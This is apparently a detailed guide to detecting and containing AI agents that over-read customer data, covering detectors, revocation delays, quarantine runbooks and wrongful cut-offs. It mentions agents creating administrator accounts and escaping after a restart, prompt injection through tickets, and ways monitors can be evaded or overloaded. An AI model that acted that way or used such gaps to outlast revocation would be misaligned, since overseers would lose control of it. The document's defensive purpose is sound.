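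Bedrock Data says its product can stop an agent from downloading regulated personal data. It also says the product detects when a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis accumulate over several calls, and can hide one of them. This would address a weakness of checks that consider each call separately. The company claims "minimal latency", but the announcement gives no measured delay, detection rate or false-alarm rate, so a buyer can't use it to verify that the product works.

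Inferring a task's purpose is also hardest when the request sets no limits, which is when it matters most. If a manager asks an agent why customers are unhappy without limiting how many records it can read, no product can infer a limit that the manager never had in mind. It would be safer to ask the manager how many records the job needs.

### From staged tests to live traffic

Most of these results come from tests in which researchers created both the attacks and the ordinary work. Half the sessions in the TraceAegis clinic test were abnormal, far more than the one in 250,000 assumed for the support agent. The false-alarm rates in the tests of TraceAegis, Tether, SafetyDrift and the rule-triggered judge ranged from about 3% to 12%. At those rates, the 5,000 support sessions would produce between about 170 and 590 false alarms a day, compared with five for a simple limit of 150 records.

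Those rates may not carry over either. In Sistla and colleagues' test, auto mode wrongly stopped 35.3% of harmless sessions in one collection of tasks and 5.7% in the other, with the same judge and settings. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* describes another detector, trained on 35,000 artificial sessions, that flagged 66.7% of harmless data. A company can measure its own false-alarm rate by running a detector on a month of recorded sessions. It will still need to stage attacks to measure how many the detector catches, because it will have few real ones.

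| Method | Best at catching | Main gap | Delay and cost | Can it run inline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned order (TraceAegis) | Unfamiliar sequences, and familiar ones with wrong details | Over-reach that was already common in past sessions | Needs examples for each agent; delay not measured | Possibly; tested on recorded sessions |
| Written rules (Agent-C, Tether) | Any action that breaks a rule | Harm that no rule describes | Agent-C made tasks 44% longer | Yes |
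| Prediction (ProbGuard) | Sessions that approach a violation in stages | A single large export | 5 to 50 milliseconds a check for the household robot | Yes |
| Data compared with request (AgentRaft) | Unnecessary fields sent to others | Data read but not sent | About 11 seconds a request | No; it is a test before release |
| Language model as judge (auto mode) | Actions the user didn't authorise | Volume, if it can't see results | Roughly 0.6 to 0.7 seconds a call, plus tokens | Yes, if the work can wait |

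For the support agent, the export rule is the best place to start because it is easy to check and directly covers the most dangerous tool. A language model is more useful for double-checking the five sessions a day that pass 150 records by other means. If it wrongly flagged 10% of them, there would be one wrongful flag every two days instead of five a day. The actual error rate could be considerably higher, since large sessions look more suspicious than average ones even when they are legitimate.

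Such a judge would need the ticket, the number of records read and which customers they belonged to. The gateway can supply these as plain numbers, without the records' text, so that an instruction planted in a customer's file never reaches the judge. The gateway should hold the session's next page of records until the judge gives a verdict, and should still enforce the data budget if the judge lets the session continue.

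## Pausing, narrowing and revoking access

Holding back a page of records is one of the mildest ways to contain a session. A company can also slow the session, take away some of its permissions, revoke its credentials or stop every session the agent is running. A more severe response can take longer to work. A gateway can hold the next page immediately, while a revoked token may keep working for more than an hour.

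### Eight responses, from mild to severe

| Response | What it stops | When it takes effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the session | Fast downloads | At the next call | Lift the limit |
| Hold the next result | All further reads through the gateway | At the next result | Release the page |
| Require approval | Any call that a person refuses | At the next call | Drop the requirement |
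| Make the session read-only | Changes and deletions | At the next call, if the gateway enforces it | Restore the permissions |
| Suspend the session | The agent's next step | When the host freezes the process | Resume the process |
| Revoke its credentials | New requests with those credentials, including from copies | After seconds, or as much as 90 minutes | Issue new credentials |
| Block its network traffic | Transfers to the blocked addresses | When the firewall applies the rule | Remove the rule |
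| Stop every session of the agent | All the agent's work | When the slowest of the steps above is complete | Restart the sessions and repair half-finished work |

Holding a call is usually a better first response than refusing it, because an error may prompt the agent to look for another route to the same data. The gateway has to keep the connection open during the hold, because many programs give up on a slow call and send it again.

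A call that requires approval releases no data until a person approves it, but that person needs to know what the call will do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource and the destination as well as the tool's name. "Export 200 customers to the agent for ticket 9071" is much easier to judge than "use the export tool".

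Making a session read-only does little to stop an agent from taking too much data. It would have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database, but the support agent's export only reads data, so it would still run. The gateway should instead withdraw the export tool and allow lookups only for the customer on the ticket. It can also withdraw the email tool so that the agent can't email data it has already read.

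Some responses take much longer to undo than to apply. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* warns that an account re-enabled soon after being disabled typically takes 15 minutes to work again in SharePoint Online and Teams, and 35 to 40 minutes in Exchange Online. If a company disables an employee's account to stop their agent and re-enables it a minute later, the employee could still be without email for over half an hour.

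### Matching the response to the evidence

*Risk-adaptive quarantine* means choosing a response by the strength of the evidence and changing it as the evidence changes. Under the earlier cost rule, if a support session reads more than 150 records, that is enough to justify pausing it, at a cost of $50. If the records also have consecutive customer numbers, the evidence is strong enough to justify stopping every session, at a cost of $20,000.

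These results assume that the whole database is still at risk. The same rule gives the number of records, at $10 each, that a response has to save to be worth its cost:

| Evidence | Chance of harm | Records a pause must save | Records a full stop must save |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 150 records | 0.4% | 1,245 | 498,000 |
| Both signals, if large sessions often show the second | 2% | 245 | 98,000 |
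| Both signals, if they are independent | 29% | 13 | 4,900 |

When there is only one signal, a full stop would have to protect more records than the database contains to be worthwhile. A pause may not be worthwhile either if a budget already limits the session to 260 records, because pausing at 150 could protect only the remaining 110. The company should let such a session continue at the pace the budget allows and pause it if a second signal appears.

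Whether a full stop is justified at 29% also depends on the cause. Pausing the suspicious session already protects the records it would have taken, so the other sessions would have to account for the 4,900 records. That is plausible if an attacker has planted an instruction in a help article that every session reads, or has stolen a token that all the sessions share. If the instruction is in one customer's ticket, stopping the other 70 or so sessions would probably protect no additional records.

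A short hold lets software gather evidence before releasing more records. While the gateway holds a page, it can check whether the customer numbers are consecutive, whether they match the ticket and whether the page contains a decoy. If nothing looks wrong, it releases the page after a second or two and the customer barely notices.

### Why ending the process isn't enough

AWS lists stopping an agent's process without revoking its credentials as a common mistake, because the agent can then restart with the same identity and permissions. Many companies run software that restarts failed processes automatically, so an agent could be running again within seconds of an analyst killing it.

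Revoking the credentials without stopping the process isn't enough either. OpenAI treats the two as separate operations because ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already underway. If the support agent could request the whole customer table in a single query, the database would check the credential when the query arrived and might keep sending rows after the revocation. With pages of 200 records, the agent has to make a new call for each page, so the database can refuse the next one.

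### Why a revoked token can keep working

Many agents get their tokens through OAuth 2.0, a standard for delegating access. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) distinguishes two designs for access tokens. If the token is a handle, the server receiving it has to check with the login service to find out what it allows. A self-contained token carries its permissions and expiry time in signed text, so the server can check it without contacting that service.

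A server can accept a self-contained token without contacting the login service, which saves a message on every call. But the server then has no way to detect that somebody has cancelled the token. Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, issues tokens of this kind, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a study by the security company ERNW. After an administrator disables an account and revokes its sessions, an access token can remain valid for up to 90 minutes, long enough for the support agent to copy its database 27 times.

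Microsoft tried giving tokens shorter lifetimes and found that this made its services less reliable without removing the risk. Servers can instead regularly download a revocation list, which shows which tokens are no longer valid. ERNW notes that a proposed OAuth standard for such lists expired without adoption. If a server updated its list every 30 seconds, the support agent could still read 30,000 records between updates. A company whose agents all go through one gateway can avoid this delay by keeping the list there and checking it on every call.

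With token introspection, the server checks with the login service whether a token is still active. Servers may store the answer to save traffic, but Richer (2015) warns in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* that a revoked token can then keep working until the stored answer expires. If the server stored answers for a minute, the support agent could read up to 60,000 records after revocation. For highly sensitive data, Richer suggests storing nothing and checking every time.

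Microsoft rejected introspection for Entra ID because an extra message on every call would add too much overhead at its scale. The overhead would be small for the support agent. Its sessions together read about 70 records a minute, so introspection on every call would add at most about 70 short messages a minute.

### Sending revocations to every system

Shared security signals let the login service notify other systems when it revokes access, so they don't have to keep checking. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the messages. A "session revoked" message can identify one session by its number, or every session that matches a given user and device. Other messages report a change in a token's permissions or a move between low, medium and high risk. A company could use the risk message for risk-adaptive quarantine, for example by having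 each system block bulk export at medium risk and refuse all access at high risk.

The OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body, approved the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) as a final specification in September 2025. The foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for products that exchange CAEP messages. Its use cases cover revoked sessions, changed credentials and device compliance, but not risk levels, so a company that wants to send risk levels between two vendors' products should check that both support them.

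Entra ID has used an early form of this system since 2020, but ERNW found that only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens it could inspect (about 4.5%) supported it. Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault, which holds secrets, were among those that didn't. Even when a service supports the system, an application gets a token that works with it only by requesting one, and ERNW found that Microsoft's own applications often didn't. Companies also have no public way to connect their own servers, so the support agent's database couldn't receive the messages directly.

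Agents with their own accounts get even less protection. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, support for such accounts covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to data in Microsoft 365. Three events trigger revocation, and each affects the whole account: disabling it, deleting it, or finding that it is at high risk. If all the support agent's sessions share one account, the company would have to stop them all to cut off a single session for $50 with this system.

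Microsoft also lets tokens under this system last up to 28 hours, reasoning that it can cancel them at any time. If a message doesn't arrive, or the company's reason for cutting off access isn't on Microsoft's list, a thief could use the token for far longer than an ordinary one. ERNW saw the long lifetime at only seven of the 33 services. Administrators can bring the lifetime back to 60–90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in.

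### Delays at Microsoft, Google and AWS

Revocation time depends heavily on credential type, even within one platform. The last column of this table shows how much the support agent could read at full speed before revocation takes effect.

| Action | Delay | Records read meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a Google service account key | About 5 seconds | 5,000 |
| Revoke access to SharePoint Online or Teams | Mostly 10 to 40 seconds | 10,000 to 40,000 |
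| Delete a new-style key for Google's Gemini | About 1 minute | 60,000 |
| Change a Google Cloud access policy | Typically 2 minutes, sometimes 7 or more | 120,000 or more |
| Change permissions on AWS | Possibly a few minutes | Most or all of the database |
| Revoke access to Exchange Online | Up to 5 minutes | All 200,000 |
| Delete an older Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes | All 200,000 |
| Revoke access to a Microsoft service outside the new system | Up to 90 minutes | All 200,000 |

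ERNW measured the Microsoft times for SharePoint, Teams and Exchange by triggering each kind of event and then trying the token every 10 seconds until the service rejected it. The times are rough because ERNW took only three measurements for each combination. Microsoft allows for delays of up to 15 minutes.

The figures for Google's keys come from *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, by Leon at the security company Aikido. In ten trials, deleted keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes. Deletions reached Google's servers at different times, so a deleted key worked on some calls and failed on others. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Even at 5%, the support agent could read about 50 records a second by repeating its calls. Google closed Leon's report without fixing the problem, but its service account keys stop working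 much sooner after deletion, which suggests that a fix is possible.

Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* is the source for the policy delay. Google Cloud says that changes to a group's membership can take even longer, sometimes hours, to reach every system, and that removing a member generally takes longer than adding one. Removing the support agent from a group of approved database readers would therefore be a poor way to cut off its access in an emergency.

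According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, nobody can revoke a temporary credential once AWS has issued it, but AWS checks the credential's permissions every time it is used. Administrators therefore cut off access by adding a rule that denies requests made with the credential. The rule may take a few minutes to work, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*.

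In ERNW's tests, the fastest way to block a token was a rule that allowed access only from certain network addresses. Microsoft's services immediately refused tokens from any other address in every measurement, with no need to revoke them. A company could use such a rule to make tokens useless outside its gateway. It has to set the rule in advance, because Microsoft says policy changes can take up to a day to reach every service.

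### Copied keys, refresh tokens, child agents and queued jobs

Revoking the credential in the agent's current session may leave other ways in, and a copied key can keep working for some time afterward. For Google's older API keys, Leon recommends assuming that deletion takes 30 minutes and watching for use of the key throughout. Watching is harder than it should be because Google's usage graph groups requests made with any deleted key under one "unknown" label, so requests from a forgotten program with an old key would look the same as a thief's.

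An agent or thief can also create new credentials during the delay before revocation takes effect. Leon cites research by Eduard Agavriloae in which a deleted AWS key kept working for four seconds, long enough to create new credentials. In July, an agent at OpenAI created an administrator account. Responders should look for accounts and keys created during the session, and support agents should not have permission to create either.

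A *refresh token* is a longer-lasting credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens. If responders cancel only the access token, the agent may get another, so they should cancel the refresh token first and then any remaining access tokens. The standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues requires login services to support cancelling refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens.

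Under that standard, a login service accepts a cancellation request only from the program to which it issued the token, so the monitor needs the agent's own client credentials or a separate administrator's tool. The service also reports success when the token in the request is invalid, so a monitor that sent a truncated token would receive the same reply as one that had cancelled the right token. The only reliable check is therefore to try the old token and see whether the database refuses it.

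The "revoke active sessions" button described in AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* blocks only sessions that began before the click or within about 30 seconds after it. If the support agent's software automatically requests a new session a minute later, the agent regains access, so the company also has to stop the software from requesting sessions.

The same button cuts off everyone who uses the role, which is a shared set of permissions. AWS also lets an administrator deny one session by name, which for the support agent could be its ticket number. This would keep the cost of a mistake near $50. But a session's name can change when an agent uses one role to take on another, as it might when starting a child agent, so a denial by name can miss it. Another label, the source identity, can't change and carries over to later roles. The company has to set it when the session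 starts, and should give each session its own value. Administrators must also check for permissions attached directly to a data store, because these can still allow access unless a rule explicitly denies it.

Queued jobs can outlast the session that created them. AWS notes that command-line jobs in its employee login system keep running until the login session behind them expires. According to AWS's *Revoke user access*, a disabled user with an open login session can still take on new roles until an administrator removes their access. An agent that works through an employee's login could presumably also keep running jobs and take on new roles.

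Some systems stop jobs partway. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation*, written for users of its identity-management software, says long operations fail if somebody disables the account running them. This helps with containment but could leave an approved migration half finished. For the support agent, the scheduler should store the session ID with every job so that software can cancel only the suspicious session's jobs.

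### Taking the snapshot without losing more records

AWS recommends that automatic containment start by saving the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations, because investigators may otherwise lose evidence that exists only while the agent is running. The software should then attach a deny-all rule to the agent's role and, finally, send a quarantine message so that dependent systems can switch to a fallback.

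When data is leaving quickly, taking the snapshot before revoking access lets much more of it out. If the snapshot took 20 seconds, the support agent would read another 20,000 records, worth $200,000, before the revocation started. AWS aims to isolate an agent within minutes, which is much faster than manual responses that take hours but too slow for this export.

The gateway should hold the session before anything copies its state. The host can then freeze the process, which leaves its memory intact. Even if the snapshot takes five minutes, the agent can't take any more records during that time. Once the process is frozen, software can revoke the credentials while the copying continues. The snapshot will contain customers' records and possibly working credentials, so it needs at least as much protection as the database.

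If an attacker may have copied the session's token, the gateway must hold every call that uses that token, whichever machine sends it. This works only if the database refuses connections that bypass the gateway.

The final step, sending the quarantine message to the ticketing system, should also happen earlier, as soon as the hold begins. Otherwise, when a support session stalls, the ticketing system may start a new one for the same customer. If the ticket contains a planted instruction, the new session could begin the same export.

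AWS's second step also needs a narrower rule, because denying all access to the support agent's role would stop every session that uses it, which is the $20,000 response. OpenAI's guide recommends revoking the narrowest affected authority, and for most support incidents that will be one session's access.

### Four layers of containment

In the SANS and AWS guidance, as Help Net Security describes it, containment acts on four layers at once. For the support agent, each catches something that the others could miss:

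| Layer | What it could catch |
|---|---|
| Revoke credentials and suspend sessions | A thief using a copied token |
| Block outbound traffic | A leftover script sending out records already exported |
| Disable tools and freeze the agent's state | The agent's next export call |
| Restrict data and increase logging | Another session reading the same table |

It makes sense to use all four together because they take effect at different speeds. If revocation takes five minutes to reach one service, disabling the export tool can still stop the agent at once. But a company that used all four on every session above 150 records would apply them to about five sessions a day, nearly all of them legitimate. When a session first passes that threshold, disabling its tools is enough, and the company can hold the other three measures until there is a second signal.

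The guidance recommends suspension over warnings, on the grounds that an agent won't stop to reconsider as a person would. That claim is too sweeping, because warnings worked fairly well in the household robot test. Suspension is still the safer choice for an agent that can reach a customer database.

### Separating the flag from the block

MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, lets a person decide whether to block an agent. In its *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, one policy monitors an agent's traffic and flags problems such as leaked personal data or prompt injection. A second policy, the kill switch, blocks the agent only after someone reviews the flag and chooses to quarantine it. The reviewer can reverse the quarantine within seconds.

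This design avoids automatic wrongful cut-offs, but it can't stop a 200-second export unless a reviewer happens to be watching. Its kill switch is also unusual because it blocks the agent's access to its language model, not to the database. The agent can no longer decide what to do next, but a script it has already started could keep exporting pages, and the agent's database token would remain valid.

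Both policies must identify the agent in the same way, or the kill switch won't block the agent that the first policy flagged. By default, MuleSoft waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same agent, problem and verdict. If all the support agent's sessions shared one identity, a false alarm at 9:00 could suppress a real alert at 9:30. The company can shorten the wait to one minute or give each session its own identity.

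The kill switch is better suited to stopping every session after software has paused the suspicious one. OpenAI's guide likewise limits automatic responses to well-defined actions that the company has approved in advance, and leaves serious or unclear incidents to people.

### A timed runbook for the support agent

Suppose the company has no record budget yet, and the session for ticket 9071 makes its first export call at 14:03:12. The agent has read 10 records so far, and the page it requests would bring its total to 210.

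| Time after the call | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Hold the page, and hold all other calls that use the session's credentials | Gateway |
| 1 second | Look for a second signal; if there is none, ask the ticket's owner about the export and keep holding | Gateway |
| 2 seconds | If there is one, freeze the process, block its outbound traffic, bar new sessions on the ticket and page an analyst | Software |
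| 5 seconds | Start the snapshot; cancel the refresh token, then the access tokens, child agents and queued jobs | Software |
| 1 minute | Try the old token on a harmless query; if it still works, block it at the database | Software |
| 5 minutes | Decide whether the cause could affect other sessions, and stop them all if it could | Analyst |
| 15 minutes | If nobody has answered, page a second analyst and keep the session on hold | Software |
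| 30 minutes | Check for later use of the credentials and for any new accounts or keys | Analyst |

In this session the second signal appears at once, because the held page contains 200 customers in numerical order. The loss stays at 10 records even if the analyst takes 15 minutes to answer. If the hold failed and the company relied on a revocation that took 40 seconds to work, the agent would get about 45,000 records, including those it took in the five seconds before the revocation began.

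These times are targets for a drill, and AWS recommends testing containment every quarter. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, proposes "Time-to-Contain" as one of its security metrics. For the support agent, the company should measure it from the first export call until the database refuses every copy of the token. Stopping the clock when the analyst clicks "revoke" would leave out the delay that varies most.

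## Avoiding and repairing wrongful cut-offs

Real mass downloads are so rare that nearly every session a monitor stops will be doing legitimate work. The $50 assumed for wrongly pausing one support session covers a short delay for one customer. A stop can cost far more if it leaves work half done, spreads to other systems or keeps people waiting for hours.

### Outages caused by security software

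On 11 February 2026, Railway, the hosting provider in the PocketOS case, switched on new rules for detecting abuse of its platform. The rules also matched legitimate programs, including customers' databases, and Railway's software shut them down. *Incident Report* (Over, 2026) reports that this affected about 3% of the platform's services.

Engineers noticed the problem after 14 minutes and reverted the rules nine minutes later, but the last affected service wasn't restarted until almost four hours after the rules went live. In the meantime, Railway's dashboard still showed some stopped services as active, and so many customers redeployed their programs that the platform slowed for everyone. Atuin (2026), which synchronises developers' command histories, had moved to Railway about two months earlier. It was down for about two hours, its longest outage in roughly five years.

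Three months later, Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's own account in an automated action that affected many customers. Khanduri and De Arkland explain in *Incident Report* (2026) that Railway had its account back within 20 minutes of the first failures, but the outage lasted about eight hours because disks, machines and networking each needed separate recovery. According to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026), the platform had 3 million users, who couldn't reach their database backups during the outage.

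One protective action can also set off another. In April 2025, Microsoft found that it had mistakenly logged some users' refresh tokens, so it invalidated them as a precaution. Cyber Security News reports that this caused five hours of false alerts that users' credentials might have leaked. *Microsoft Entra Lockouts Spark Concern Over New Security Feature Rollout* (Apostol, 2025) reports that administrators at several organisations found accounts locked, and that many blamed a new Microsoft feature that locks accounts with leaked credentials. A company that revokes the support agent's tokens should therefore send the incident number to its other monitors, so that they don't treat the resulting failed logins as a new attack.

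### Stopping without breaking other work

If software freezes the support agent between issuing a refund and recording it, the next session may pay the customer again. The company can prevent this by defining safe stopping points, where no action is half finished. The gateway holds all reads immediately but gives the session up to five seconds to complete a write it has begun. No customer data gets out in that time, as long as the permitted writes don't include emails or uploads. Somebody has to work out which writes belong together, and do so again whenever the agent gets a new tool. If there is strong evidence of an attack, it is better to freeze the session anyway and correct the refund by hand.

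Other systems may also depend on the agent. AWS recommends that workflows detect when an agent is unavailable and switch to a safe fallback path. For the support agent, this could mean sending the ticket to a person. That works if one session is cut off, but the agent handles about 208 tickets an hour. If a person can handle eight an hour, replacing the agent would take 26 people, more than most companies will keep in reserve. A cheaper fallback would accept every ticket, tell customers how long they will wait and pass only urgent requests to staff.

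The fallback works only if it does not depend on anything the cut-off disables. During the May outage, Railway's services on AWS and on its own machines kept running, but nobody could reach them once saved routing information expired, because the system that supplied that information was in Google Cloud. Similarly, a staff queue that reads customer records through the support agent's account would fail when that account was cut off.

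Large planned jobs, such as a database migration, can exceed the ordinary limits if they are approved in advance, as described earlier. But anyone who takes over an approved job can read everything it covers, although they can send the records only to the approved destination.

A faulty rule can stop many sessions before anybody notices. If a new rule matched every support session and ran for 14 minutes, the time Railway's ran before engineers noticed, it would stop the 70 sessions already running and about 49 new ones, costing about $5,950 at $50 each. The company could limit the software to stopping seven sessions before a person has to confirm the next, which would reduce the cost to $350.

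In a real attack on all 70 sessions, however, this cap would leave 63 running. With the data budget described earlier, those sessions could read 6,930 records, worth $69,300, while the company waited five minutes for a person. Without a budget, any one of them could copy the whole database. The company should therefore introduce the budget before the cap. Once the software reaches the cap, it should also withdraw the export tool from every session, since ordinary support work rarely needs it.

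Some agents do work that can't safely stop, such as sending engineers to gas leaks. The company should exempt these agents from full revocation but still narrow their access, for example to one customer record a minute. A thief with such an agent's token could then take 60 records an hour, worth $600, until somebody blocked the thief another way. Attackers will look for exempt accounts, so the exemption should cover only the few calls that the emergency work needs.

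### When people work around the control

A user whose agent keeps stopping may paste customers' details into a personal chatbot instead, where the company has no log and no way to intervene. After Railway's May outage, one customer moved to another cloud provider within about a day, and an employee can change tools much faster. The best remedy is a quick, monitored way to get a large task approved. Reviewing these requests takes staff time, but less than investigating a leak from a tool nobody knew about. If agent use suddenly falls in a team with many pauses, people may have switched to unmonitored tools.

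Managers may also switch the control off. The company should not ban this entirely, because a faulty rule sometimes has to be disabled quickly, as happened at Railway. It can let a manager disable one rule for one group of sessions for 24 hours, and record the manager's name in the log. This leaves a gap in detection, so the data budget should stay on throughout.

### Cut-offs that outsiders trigger on purpose

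An outsider may want to trigger the monitor. A customer could write a ticket telling the support agent to export every record, expecting the monitor to stop the agent. Stopping the whole agent would cost the company $20,000 and leave every other customer waiting, while pausing only that session would just delay the answer to the attacker's own ticket. This is another reason to limit automatic responses to the session, ticket and customer account involved.

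Attackers can target the checks themselves. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) found that short, harmless-looking text could make one safety filter reject more than 97% of ordinary requests. *From Shield to Target* (2026) shows that planted text can also overload a check that several agents share, delaying all those agents.

*From Shield to Target* warns that some systems let actions through when a check runs out of time or computing power. For the support agent, the gateway should give each session its own share of checking capacity and a time limit. If the check doesn't finish, the gateway can still allow a lookup of the customer on the ticket but should refuse an export. During an attack that keeps checks from finishing, legitimate exports would have to wait.

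Planted text can keep stopping an agent long after it first appears. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, describes how outsiders could halt agents that used Anthropic's Claude models by planting a phrase meant for software testing. Each new attempt failed until somebody removed the phrase from the conversation history. Anthropic had fixed this by May 2026. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026) describes a case in which finding the cause took 12 hours because the agent's scheduled runs ended without an error. The monitoring system should record the reason for every automatic stop and the last material the agent read, so that staff can spot a ticket or document that repeatedly stops sessions.

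### Who restores access, and on what evidence

| What the software stopped | Who restores it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| One page of records, on a single signal | The employee responsible for the ticket | The records fit the task |
| One session, with its credentials revoked | An analyst | The cause is clear, the old token no longer works, and no jobs or new accounts remain |
| Every session of the agent | An analyst and the manager responsible for the agent | All of the above, and a test showing that the fix works |

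AWS advises requiring more than one person to authorise restoring an agent, to help prevent premature reactivation. A manager whose customers are waiting has a strong reason to restart the agent and may not know what the investigators have found, while an analyst knows more about the attack but less about the work that has to resume. OpenAI took a slower approach after its agents got out again within about a day of the restart in July. It decided separately for each workload and set conditions for the workload's network access, prompts, monitoring and review.

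Requiring two approvals for every paused support session would be excessive, and a second person doesn't help much without clear evidence to judge. DigitalOcean, a cloud hosting company, described a case from May 2019 in which two employees reviewed the same customer and made different mistakes.

The customer, a company called Raisup, started ten virtual servers at close to full load. DigitalOcean's software misidentified this as cryptocurrency mining, locked the account and switched the servers off. One of the main safeguards was a check of payment history, but Raisup was running on free credit and had little payment history. Raisup replied to the automatic ticket within 13 minutes but waited 12 hours for an employee to unlock the account. The employee forgot to mark the heavy load as approved, so the software locked the account again three hours later. After Raisup had waited another 29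 hours, a different employee permanently refused access. DigitalOcean restored the account only after Raisup complained on Twitter, about 49 hours after the first lock.

Remembering an approval matters just as much for the support agent. If software stops the session for the business customer with 180 accounts, and a reviewer lets it continue without raising its limit, the software will stop it again at the next page of records. The reviewer should raise the limit to, say, 200 for that session only.

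Some users can restore their own access. In November 2026, Google wrongly locked a software developer out of an account. TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake* reports that the developer got it back after senior people at Google spotted the error, which most users can't count on. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then announced that the company would use text-message verification more widely so that more people could resolve such lockouts "in seconds", according to ETV Bharat's *Account Disabling Was Mistake, Not Linked To Gemini And Antigravity* (2026).

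This check is suitable when Google suspects that somebody has stolen an account. It wouldn't catch an agent following a planted instruction, because the rightful user would pass and the export would resume. To catch that, the question has to be about the task, such as whether the employee asked the agent to open 180 accounts for this customer.

### Resuming without repeating work

Before a session resumes, the company has to find out which of its actions went through. A call may have succeeded even though the cut-off kept the reply from reaching the agent. To make retries safe, software can attach an *idempotency key*, a unique number, to each write. If the payment system receives the same number twice, it returns the first result and doesn't pay again. The software must save the number before making the call, and the receiving system must support such keys. If it doesn't, a reviewer must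 check whether the refund went through before the agent tries again.

After a wrongful stop, the host can resume the frozen process with new credentials. If a planted instruction caused the stop, resuming the process would bring the instruction back, so the company should instead start a new session with a cleaned copy of the ticket and a list of completed actions.

A full stop also creates a backlog. If the support agent is down for 30 minutes, about 104 tickets will be waiting. Starting them all at once could overload the database or trigger the monitor again. In May, a surge of repeated requests from Railway led GitHub to limit Railway's connections, which temporarily kept users from logging in. Railway had to release its queue gradually. The support agent could run at twice its ordinary rate, about seven new sessions a minute, and clear the backlog in half an hour. At that rate, it would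 read about 140 records a minute, just within the agent-wide budget.

The message to the customer should say that an automatic check has paused the request, what has already happened, when to expect an answer and how to reach a person. It might read: "Your refund has gone through. We are checking the rest of your request and will reply by 15:10." It shouldn't accuse the customer, as Google did when its message suggested that a bot might have created the developer's account. DigitalOcean concluded that its unexplained final refusal had left the customer feeling helpless. The message also shouldn't reveal the exact limit, because an attacker could then stay just below it.

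### CryptoDrop, an earlier test of stopping in time

Years before companies gave agents access to databases, researchers measured how much is lost before access is cut off. *CryptoLock (and Drop It)*, a 2016 paper by Scaife, Carter and colleagues, presented CryptoDrop, which watches for ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them. CryptoDrop looks for changes in a file's type, for a new version that no longer resembles the old one, and for an increase in how random the data looks. Each sign adds to a program's score. When the score passes a limit, CryptoDrop pauses the program's access to the disk and asks the user whether to let the program continue.

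The researchers ran 492 ransomware samples on a computer with 5,099 test files. CryptoDrop stopped them all, after a median loss of 10 files and a maximum of 33. The median loss would be equivalent to about 390 records in the support agent's database. The comparison is imperfect, because a backup can replace a file lost to ransomware but can't undo the copying of a customer record.

CryptoDrop wrongly stopped one of 30 ordinary programs, the compression program 7-zip, when it made an archive of the user's documents. This is the same difficulty as with the database migration, because compressing many files looks like encrypting them and only the user knows the purpose. The limit was a score of 200. A limit of 100 would also have stopped Excel, which reached 150, and the photo program Lightroom, which reached 107.

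One wrongful stop in 30 programs is little evidence of how often a user would face one in a month. Security specialists quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Two Ways to Stop Ransomware in Its Tracks* also warned that tests on mock files don't match the messiness of the real world. CryptoDrop could rely on a user at the keyboard to answer its question, but a support session may stop at three in the morning, when nobody is there to answer.

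The order in which ransomware attacked files also affected how many were lost. One family began with the smallest files, some too small for the comparison of old and new versions to work, and its samples typically encrypted 29 files before CryptoDrop stopped them. When the researchers removed the smallest files and ran one sample again, it encrypted only 7. Similarly, a company that tests its monitor only with exports in order of customer number could see much smaller losses than an attacker using a different order would cause.

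### Testing before software may stop anyone

The company can begin by replaying a month of recorded sessions through the monitor. About 150 of the support agent's 150,000 sessions should exceed 150 records, and a reviewer spending five minutes on each could check them all in 12.5 hours. A replay can't show how the agent would react to a refusal, because none of the original calls was refused. To test that, the company has to rerun the agent on closed tickets with the monitor switched on. Dehghantanha recommends running each scenario several times, because agents' behaviour varies, and never letting the system under test grade itself.

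The next step is shadow mode, in which the monitor watches live sessions and logs what it would have stopped but lets everything continue. Railway did this before its February outage and the new rules seemed accurate, but the dry run started only about two hours before they went live. A rule that wrongly stops five support sessions a day has about a two-thirds chance of flagging none in two hours. Over two weeks it would produce about 70 flags, and the trial should include a billing day. The data budget should stay on throughout, because the monitor won't stop a real download during the trial.

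Shadow mode may not reveal every fault. Railway had also tested its rules extensively outside its live system, but it saw the wrongful matches only after it switched the rules on. It has since promised longer observation periods, tests on a wider range of common programs and separate rollouts for different groups of customers.

The company should then stage a mass download from a separate table of 200,000 invented customers behind the same gateway. Testers should try an export at full speed, a slow one at 8 records a minute, one in random order and one spread over many sessions. They should also try using a copied token on another machine. The company must leave these test sessions out of the baseline.

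Staged attacks can make responders less careful. After the 27 June alert, OpenAI's staff traced the suspicious activity to a test and let it continue. If the company runs frequent drills, an analyst may assume that a real export is another drill. The person in charge of a drill should have a code that responders can check within seconds. Responders should treat any alert without that code as real.

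When the company first lets the monitor act, it should only slow sessions down, which is the mildest response. A trial on 5% of sessions would produce just one flag every four days, so it is better to start with half of all sessions. If there is no serious trouble after two weeks and about 35 flags, the company can move on to holding pages, and later to suspending sessions.

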